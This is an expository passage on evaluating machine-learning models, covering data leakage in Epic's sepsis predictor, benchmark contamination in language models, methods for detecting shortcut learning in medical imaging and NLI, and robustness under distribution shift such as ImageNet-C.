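The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before any such order, version 1 did no better than guessing and caught only one in five cases at the hospital's alert threshold.

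Version 1's reliance on doctors' orders probably does not explain its whole drop of 0.15. The simple model also lost 0.09 when Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off earlier, because less information was available and the task was harder. The extra 0.06 is what one would expect if version 1 also relied on signs of the doctors' suspicion.

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said they suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", Becker's Hospital Review reported. Epic replied that other organizations with different workflows had published evidence that the model helped patients. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* measured a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in 2023.

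### Version 2 needs its own evidence

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures lowered the AUC by just 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis onset.

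The fault found in version 1 therefore does not carry over to version 2 in the same form. But doctors saw version 2's alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so this would inflate the score. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, which is some evidence against a large effect.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis used to train the model. It did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it was 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate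 order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before doctors recognized sepsis, but the lactate result casts some doubt on that.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. As with ungradable eye photographs, the AUC does not cover these cases, for which the model gives no usable answer.

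Even the choice of which predictions to score can use information from the future. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated an untuned version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They first took each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, but it relied on knowing when sepsis would begin, which doctors don't know in advance. When they instead compared each hour's score with whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62.

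The size of this gap depends on the method and the hospital. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, and the AUC fell only to between 0.75 and 0.85 for predictions 12 hours ahead.

The formal time of sepsis onset may be too late a cutoff for evaluation. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reported that the 153 clinicians it surveyed would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before formal onset. An evaluation that stops at formal onset can therefore credit a model for warnings that come after a doctor would have acted.

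### Test questions in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on vast collections of text, which often include questions from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Researchers call this contamination. A model can then score well by remembering answers it could not have worked out.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a clean version of a model with a heavily contaminated one. The clean version was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the contaminated version on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, and the contaminated version averaged 53.3%. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies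 of a mathematics benchmark. Scores improved sharply at around 100 copies.

Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data does not remove all leakage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, both programming benchmarks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

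They then measured the effect on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. They trained models on reworded versions of half of its questions, mixed into other data at about 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, even though the models had not been trained on any version of those questions. In a related experiment with heavier training, scores on a different set of detective puzzles did not rise, which suggests that the models had learned to handle one benchmark rather than to reason better. That evidence is weak, however, because the model scored close to chance on the detective puzzles to begin with. The search had also found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows that contamination at this rate can raise scores but does not measure how inflated Olmo 3's own MuSR score is.

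An evaluator might try to correct a contaminated score by dropping the questions the model has memorized. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, show why this can fail. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which 30 hard ones are in the training data (invented figures). The model answers all 30 from memory, but would otherwise have got 9 of them right. It gets 49 of the other 70 right. The remaining questions are easier, so dropping the memorized ones gives a score of 70%, whereas the model would have scored 58% on the full benchmark without leakage.

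| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Count every question | 79/100 = 79% |
| Drop the 30 memorized questions | 49/70 = 70% |
| Use what the model would have scored without contamination | 58/100 = 58% |

Dropping the memorized questions removes hard ones, so the remaining test is too easy. To recover the 58%, the evaluator must estimate how the model would have done on the 30 questions if it had not memorized them, for instance by using a second model's results on them.

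The evaluator must also know which questions the model has memorized. Wei and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add a few test questions to the training data at known rates and use them to calibrate a memorization detector. Calibrating simple detectors took no more than about ten such questions. These detectors were nearly perfect for questions that appeared in the training data at least 64 times, but little better than guessing for those that appeared once. Only the developer can use this method, because it requires control of the training data.

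### The audit, in order

Suppose a hospital has a model that uses a photograph and the patient's record to predict whether eye disease will become severe within a year. The hospital has 10,000 records from 3,000 patients, collected between 2020 and 2025. Before starting, the tester sets aside a final test set containing the 2025 records of patients who do not appear in earlier years, and keeps the rest for development. The AUCs below are invented.

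| Evaluation on the development data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split, all features | 0.95 |
| After removing features recorded too late | 0.91 |
| After also removing duplicates | 0.90 |
| With all of a patient's records on the same side of the split | 0.87 |
| Also training on 2020–2023 and testing on new patients from 2024 | 0.85 |

The tester first writes down when each feature becomes known and when the model has to make its prediction. A booking for laser treatment must be removed from the features if staff make it after a specialist has found the disease. Staff sometimes fill in fields later, so the date in the record may not show when the information became known, and the tester should ask the people who enter the data. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form for this kind of check, in which researchers argue that each type of leakage is absent.

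The next step is to look for test examples that duplicate training examples. Comparing files finds exact copies, but finding resized or cropped photographs requires a search for similar images, and finding reworded test questions requires a search by meaning. Oversampling can also create duplicates, so it must be done after the split and only on the training data.

The split should match how the hospital will use the model. If the hospital will use it on new patients, all records from one patient should be on the same side of the split. If it will be used at new clinics, all records from one clinic should stay together. If it will predict the future, the test cases should be later than the training cases. Even a correct split does not remove any shortcut that the training and test cases share.

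The fall from 0.87 to 0.85 in the last row may have causes other than leakage. The time-ordered split may leave fewer training cases, and the patients may have changed since 2023. The tester can separate these effects by repeating the random split by patient with a training set the same size as in the time-ordered split, as Roth did. Whatever the cause, 0.85 is the better estimate for a model that will be used on future patients.

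The developer chooses the configuration, seed and alert threshold using the development data, then scores the finished model once on the 2025 patients. If the result is disappointing and the developer changes the model and tests it again on the same patients, the developer is using the test set to choose a model and needs new patients to get an unbiased score.

The baseline also needs an error range. Developers often compute one from the five cross-validation scores by dividing their standard deviation by √5 and taking the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the result. In Roth's experiments, these supposed 95% ranges contained the AUC from a large separate test set only 55% of the time. The five scores are not independent, because their training sets overlap. Leaving out the division by √5 raised the 55% to about 87%.

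## Finding predictors the model should not be using

Even without leakage, a test score does not show what a model bases its answers on. Suppose a referral hospital's camera prints a caption in the corner of every eye photograph, and the hospital treats sicker patients than the screening clinics do. A model trained on photographs from all these places could learn to report severe disease whenever it detects a caption. The test score would not reveal this, because the hospital's test photographs have the same caption.

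The caption is an unwanted factor because it predicts the label in the data but should not influence the model's output. A decision rule based on such a factor is a shortcut if it works on the test data and fails elsewhere. A rule based on the caption would fail once a screening clinic started using the same camera.

### Deciding which factors are unwanted

A test can measure whether a factor affects the model's output, but it can't determine whether the factor should. Nearly everyone would object to the model using the caption, but whether the model should use age is harder to decide.

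*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) studied models that look for effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. In the data, patients with an effusion were 51.3 years old on average and patients without one were 48.2. Age may affect the risk of disease, so a model may have a valid reason to use it to improve accuracy. The age gap may also reflect how one hospital selected its patients, in which case it won't hold at the next hospital. Even when the link is real, a model can rely on it too heavily and miss disease in atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

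Brown and colleagues treat the influence of age as a sum of useful and harmful effects. They call it shortcut learning only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable, so the definition still depends on human judgement.

A factor can also be unwanted even though it predicts the label everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model that relies on the tube could miss a collapsed lung in emergency department patients who have not been treated yet. The same model might still be useful to a researcher looking for old cases in an archive.

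### Changing one factor and nothing else

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the requirement into a definition. Let Z be the unwanted factor, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

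apart from cases that have zero probability. For the caption, this means that the same photograph gets the same output with and without it. In the terms of a robustness claim, the target is a single prediction, the modifier is Z and the tolerance is zero.

Each real case, however, comes with only one value of Z. A tester can sometimes change it, for example by painting over a caption, but can't photograph a patient's eye as it would have looked if the patient were 20 years younger. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern an invariant model's predictions would show on ordinary data. That pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

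In the eye example, the label causes the input, because disease changes how the retina looks. Suppose a model ignores the caption completely.

| | Referral hospital (caption) | Screening clinics (no caption) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with severe disease | 30% | 5% |
| Flagged, among patients with severe disease | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged, among other patients | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged, among all patients | 30.5% | 9.3% |

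The overall rates differ only because the hospital has sicker patients, so a tester who compared them would wrongly conclude that the model uses the caption. The right check compares patients with the same label, and the model passes it.

Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review "helpful", and the unwanted factor is whether the review is positive. Here the input causes the label, because people vote after reading the review. Most positive reviews are of books, and people who buy books vote "helpful" more often. The model predicts "helpful" whenever a review is detailed, regardless of whether it is positive or about a book.

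| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are detailed | 50% | 50% |
| Detailed reviews that get a helpful vote | 90% | 50% |
| Brief reviews that get a helpful vote | 50% | 10% |
| Model predicts "helpful", among all reviews | 50% | 50% |
| Model predicts "helpful", among reviews with a helpful vote | 64% | 83% |

Here the overall rates match, but the rates within a label differ. Brief reviews get helpful votes only from generous readers, so more of the positive reviews with helpful votes are brief. The check that was right for the eye model compares rates within a label, so it would wrongly fail this model.

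An invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y in the first case and f(X) ⊥ Z in the second, where Y is the label and ⊥ means statistical independence. Fairness researchers call these conditions equalized odds and demographic parity, respectively. Demographic parity applies when Z and the label share a common cause, as with the books. If the association is purely spurious and comes only from how someone selected the examples, equalized odds applies even when the input causes the label.

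Passing the right check is necessary for invariance but does not prove it. Suppose removing the caption would add a flag for ten patients with severe disease and remove it for ten others. The flag rate would stay the same, even though 20 predictions depended on the caption.

Veitch and colleagues also proved that when the label causes the input, the invariant model with the lowest loss on the training data is also the best invariant model under distribution shift. This holds if each label is as common as before, the causal relationships are the same, and only the non-causal link between Z and the label has changed.

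### Testing with part of the input

A simple way to look for shortcuts is to remove information the task should require and see how well a model still does. Much of this work uses natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

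Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained a small model on SNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, and it scored 89.4%. A second model with the same design, trained only on the hypotheses, scored 61.6%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and nobody can judge an inference without the premise, so the model was using clues left by the people who wrote the hypotheses. For example, an easy way to write a false sentence about a boy in a pool is to say that nobody is in the pool. All 1,784 training hypotheses that contain "nobody is" are labeled as contradictions.

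Román Jaimes argues that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably reflects such clues rather than reasoning. But the 61.6% score came from a different model than the 89.4% score, so it shows that the clues are in the data, not that a model given both sentences uses them.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore context. They took examples that a model could solve from one part alone or by simple word statistics, and rewrote the rest so that the correct label changed. In one example, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara. The hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert stayed the same but was now true. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer, which was now wrong.

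On 300 edited SNLI examples, a model trained on both sentences got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. The model clearly used the premise, but the 42% suggests that it sometimes relied on clues in the hypothesis instead.

A partial-input test can also miss a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment that hid one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. In a simplified version, the label is "yes" when the two words match and "no" when they differ. A model given only one of the sentences can only guess, because neither word alone predicts the label, but a model given both can score 100% by comparing the words, without understanding either sentence.

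Deleting the premise from a trained model's input may only show how the model responds to strange inputs, because it was not trained on examples with a missing half. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". The share of answers that change measures how much the model's answers depend on the premise.

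They applied this to ten datasets and found that reliance on partial inputs depended mainly on the data. The language model GPT-3 relied more on partial inputs as they added worked examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy improved.

Medical questions that come with images have the same weakness. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a model given only the question and answer options got 53.75% right. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.63% when also given the image. The text of a medical question can contain legitimate evidence, so the first figure does not prove that the model used improper cues, but it does make the overall score a poor measure of how well a model reads images.

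*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model beat two models with access to the X-rays by 4.6 and 10.1 percentage points on the questions they shared. When asked whether an X-ray showed some finding, the text-only model answered "yes" 92.6% of the time.

### Models that recognized the hospital

The pneumonia model that picked up marks at the edges of X-rays comes from a study by Zech and colleagues, which used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

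A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the new Mount Sinai and NIH patients were scored separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, so much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

Zech and colleagues then ran an extreme partial-input test. They ignored the images and ranked each patient by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861. In about three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the healthy one was from NIH. A separate network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital.

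To test whether models used this, they built five training sets that differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
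| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the model scored higher on cases from the hospitals it was trained on and tended to score lower on cases from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 cases there had pneumonia (the score of 0.732 has a 95% range of 0.645 to 0.819). But the scores at the training hospitals rose steeply, even though pneumonia had not become easier to detect.

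### Accuracy where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

If a model uses a shortcut, its errors should concentrate in the cases where the shortcut points the wrong way. In the eye example, these are patients with a caption and no severe disease, and patients with severe disease and no caption. Suppose that among 1,000 test photographs, caption and diagnosis agree in 950 and conflict in 50. The model is 97% accurate on the first group and 40% accurate on the second (invented figures). Its overall accuracy is

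0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 94%

which looks fine. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, is 40%. With only 50 cases, the 95% range around that figure runs from about 26% to 54%. With many small groups, the lowest score would also tend to be too low by chance.

Real gaps can be nearly as large. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained the language model BERT to detect toxic comments, using a dataset that records which of eight identities, such as religions or genders, each comment mentions. Accuracy was 92.6% on average but 59.0% in the worst of the 16 combinations of identity and label. Retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups raised the worst accuracy to 71.8% and lowered the average to 91.0%.

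A low score in one group does not identify the cause. Patients with severe disease at a screening clinic may be at an earlier stage than those at the hospital, which would make them harder to diagnose with or without a caption. Measuring accuracy by group also requires someone to record the factor for every case.

### Editing one factor at a time

Paired edits come closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance. The tester changes one factor in each case and counts how many predictions change:

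flip rate = number of predictions that change / number of cases edited

Suppose the tester adds the hospital's caption to 1,000 photographs from screening clinics, and 80 predictions change, a flip rate of 8%. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with the caption, because any edit could change the prediction in a borderline case. To check, the tester adds a meaningless patch of the same size to the same photographs in place of the caption, and 15 predictions change. The caption's flip rate is 6.5 percentage points higher than the patch's. If nearly all of the 80 predictions changed from "not severe" to "severe", that would be further evidence of the suspected shortcut.

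DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used this kind of control in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They rebuilt models meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Following common practice at the time, they took positive images from one source, mostly figures in scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly. The models lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

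DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a COVID-19 model relied on laterality markers, the small letters that show the left or right side of the body. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, this raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the log odds more. In the positive image, swapping the markers lowered the log odds by 5.63, and none of the random swaps lowered them more.

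These results concern the model's score rather than its final answer. The score is a more sensitive measure, because when a prediction is confident, its score may shift a lot without crossing the threshold that would change the answer.

A flip rate of zero isn't enough to pass a model, because a classifier that always gives the same answer also has a flip rate of zero. The tester should also include edits that ought to change the answer. Román Jaimes measures consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gets both the original and the edited version right. Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0% after further training on a mix of edited pairs and ordinary examples.

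Moving a cue can also lower a model's accuracy without pulling its answer towards the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes tests of judges that look for the error in a record of events. The tests move a cue and leave the error where it was. They measure accuracy as well as whether the answer follows the cue, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it.

Writing the edits by hand is slow, and the tester has to know which factors to edit. Ravuru and Srivastava automated both steps for text. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false. They use statistical tests to select the patterns that predict a label, including on held-out data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the result. If the classifier's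 probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

For language inference, they found ten patterns. BERT used nine of them, and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. In film reviews, the method found many words that predicted the label. It could test 13 of them, and none had a significant effect when the edit preserved the sentiment, though this result comes from one model and one random seed.

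In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the correct label. When a text contained several patterns, the method usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate what each pattern does alone.

### What a probe can read

Editing works for captions and words, but a tester can't easily edit a patient's age or sex in an X-ray. Many researchers have instead studied the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from each image before it makes a prediction. They train a small model, called a probe, to predict a factor such as age or sex from those numbers.

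Brown and colleagues probed their effusion model for age. The probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age. The effusion model had therefore kept some information about age, although nobody had trained it to.

Probes can miss information too. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 detection methods in one software package and compares 13 of them on chest X-ray representations. Linear probes found sex easily but did not find race, which several other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest the networks encode race in a more complicated form.

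That may be right, but their own checks leave some doubt. Three of the 13 methods flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none, and a fourth did so when the representations had 512 numbers. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms on the artificial data, but on one of the two hospital datasets, no more than six of 13 agreed about any factor. Without the three faulty methods, only two of the remaining ten flagged race there.

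Even a reliable probe shows only that information is present. Cajas and colleagues warn that finding it does not imply that the model relies on it or that its predictions cause harm.

### Changing how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues tested whether the probe's result predicts anything about the model's errors. They gave the effusion network a second task, predicting age, and varied how strongly this task influenced the shared part of the network during training. Positive settings pushed the network to keep more information about age, and negative settings pushed it to discard some. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of the 25 settings.

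For each model, they measured the probe's error and how much the rates of correct and false alarms varied with patients' age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, removing information about age should make these rates vary less. A larger probe error means the model holds less information about age, so a negative correlation between probe error and this variation is a sign of a shortcut.

They repeated the experiment on two altered versions of the training data. In one, they dropped patients until the age gap between people with and without an effusion had grown to 11.2 years. In the other, they removed the gap.

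| Training data | Age gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 |

The method thus found the strongest sign of a shortcut where Brown and colleagues had planted one. The probe alone would not have done so, because models trained on the balanced and biased data could encode age about equally well. Among models with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

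Brown and colleagues describe these as differences in performance, but they come from a logistic regression and are changes in odds. If a model caught 80% of effusions in patients aged 50, a 47% change in the odds would mean catching about 85% or about 73% in patients aged 60, depending on the direction of the change, which is still a large gap for ten years.

Brown and colleagues also applied the method to a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly, so a shortcut seemed likely. The correlation, however, was −0.177 and not statistically significant. They conclude that a shortcut does not appear to be the cause and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people. But −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the original X-ray data,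 so the acne result is better read as inconclusive.

This test requires the training data and enough computing power to train many models, so a hospital that has bought a finished model can't run the test. It indicates whether a training method tends to produce the shortcut, but doesn't measure how much the shortcut affects any one model.

### Factors nobody listed

Every test described so far starts from a list of suspected predictors, and only UNMASK generates that list itself. It can list only predictors that a short rule about the text can express, which excludes topic and style. On the toxic comments, it recovered six of the eight identities without using identity labels, but missed "male" and "female".

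Zech and colleagues found one such predictor only by accident. Their network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones with 100% accuracy. After looking through the images, they realized that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one set with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients, so the scanner predicted the diagnosis.

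Some of these predictors are hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. In COVIDx, a widely available set of COVID-19 X-rays, these two properties alone helped to separate positive from negative cases. Three other datasets did not have this problem. The method is limited to properties that someone has already thought of, because each network has to be built for a specific one.

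DeGrave and colleagues used a more open-ended method. They trained a network to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones, and vice versa, then examined what it had changed. The network altered the lungs, as it should, but also the laterality markers and the brightness of the image borders. This method can suggest factors that nobody had considered, if a person looking at the images recognizes what has changed.

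Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, even if no one knows what the shortcut is, because its accuracy falls. But some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction from which an X-ray was taken, even in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If men are more likely to have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a model that relies partly on sex can still score well at the new one.

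## Measuring performance when conditions change without an attacker

To judge whether a new hospital would expose a shortcut, a tester needs to know how its data differ from the old data.

### Four ways for data to change

Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination, splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

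Covariate shift changes P(X), the mix of inputs, but not P(Y | X). If a screening programme expands into a region with older patients, more photographs will be cloudy from cataracts, but the correct diagnosis for any given photograph stays the same. Accuracy can still fall because the training data contained few cloudy photographs.

Label shift changes P(Y), the frequency of each label, but not P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each label. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with severe disease and 5% of the others for referral, and is then moved from a hospital where 30% of patients have severe disease to clinics where 5% do. Its AUC stays the same and its accuracy rises from 93.5% to 94.75%, but the share of flagged patients who have severe disease falls from 89% to 49%.

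Concept shift changes P(Y | X). For example, a health authority might widen its definition of severe disease, so that some photographs once labeled "not severe" now count as "severe". The photographs look the same, so only new labels can reveal the change.

A model's predictions can also change the data it is meant to predict, an effect called performative prediction. In an invented example, 40% of a group of patients would develop severe disease within a year without extra treatment. Doctors treat patients more intensively when the model predicts a higher risk, so each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point. The first model, trained on old records, predicts 40%, and the actual rate is 20%. The developer retrains on the new records, the model predicts 20%, doctors treat less, and the rate rises to 30%. Further rounds give predictions of 30%, 25% and 27.5%,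 which eventually settle at about 26.7%, where prediction and outcome agree. If each point of predicted risk lowered the actual risk by more than one point, the swings would grow.

The first model's prediction was 20 points too high because doctors acted on it, which was good for the patients. A stored test set can't show this effect, because staff collected the data before the model influenced anyone. To measure the effect, a tester has to compare clinics that use the model with similar clinics that don't.

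### Damaging images on purpose

The easiest way to test a model under changed conditions is to alter cases that already have labels. The best-known example is *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which uses the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of damage to these images, including noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, therefore has 75 damaged versions of each test image. Developers are not supposed to train on these kinds of damage.

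For each kind of damage c, the tester adds up the model's error rates E at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅, for the model) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅, for AlexNet)

The average over the 15 kinds of damage is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A second version, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images, so it measures how much the damage increases the model's error.

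The two versions can give conflicting results. Suppose damage raises model A's error rate from 10% to 30%, model B's from 25% to 35%, and the reference model's from 40% to 60% (invented figures, with one kind of damage and one severity for simplicity).

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on damaged images | 30% | 35% | A |
| Increase in error | 20 points | 10 points | B |
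| Share of accuracy kept | 70/90 = 78% | 65/75 = 87% | B |
| Corruption error | 30/60 = 50% | 35/60 = 58% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 20/20 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% | B |

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) call the share of accuracy kept the "robustness score" in *Machine Learning Robustness*. A clinic choosing between these two models should normally choose A, which makes fewer errors on both kinds of image. B becomes worth considering if conditions could get worse than those in the test. If doubling the damage also doubled the increase in each model's error rate, A would be wrong 50% of the time and B 45%.

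This happened with ResNet-50, which was much more accurate than AlexNet and had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. The choice of measure doesn't always affect which model ranks higher, though. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but did better on both measures, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8.

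The mCE gives all 15 kinds of damage equal weight, so snow counts as much as poor focus, even though an eye clinic's photographs are often out of focus and never contain snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each kind by how often it occurs in the real world, and a tester who knows those frequencies should use them. Specialists should also grade some of the damaged photographs, because heavy blur can erase the small lesions that justified the original label.

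The same paper introduced a test of how stable a model's individual predictions are. Each image becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next, and the test measures how often the model's answer changes between neighbouring frames. As images gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time. The test needs no labels, but it can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer on every frame. Stability across frames also doesn't always improve with accuracy on damaged images. Adding batch normalization to the network VGG-19 lowered its errors on damaged images but made its predictions less stable across frames.

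Whether artificial damage predicts performance under natural changes is a separate question, which later sections take up.

### Rebuilding a famous test set

A tester can also collect new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the process that produced ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and paid online workers to check them. On the 10,000 new images, models' accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

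Chance can't explain this, since a sample of 10,000 gives an error range of about one point. A more worrying explanation was that researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, which can inflate scores in the same way as keeping the luckiest of ten seeds. If this reuse were the cause, later models' gains should have been smaller on the new images. They were larger, at about 1.1 points for each point gained on the old test, and the ranking of models hardly changed. This is strong evidence against the usual form of overfitting to a test set, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

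The other explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the labeled object. They then built three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
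| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

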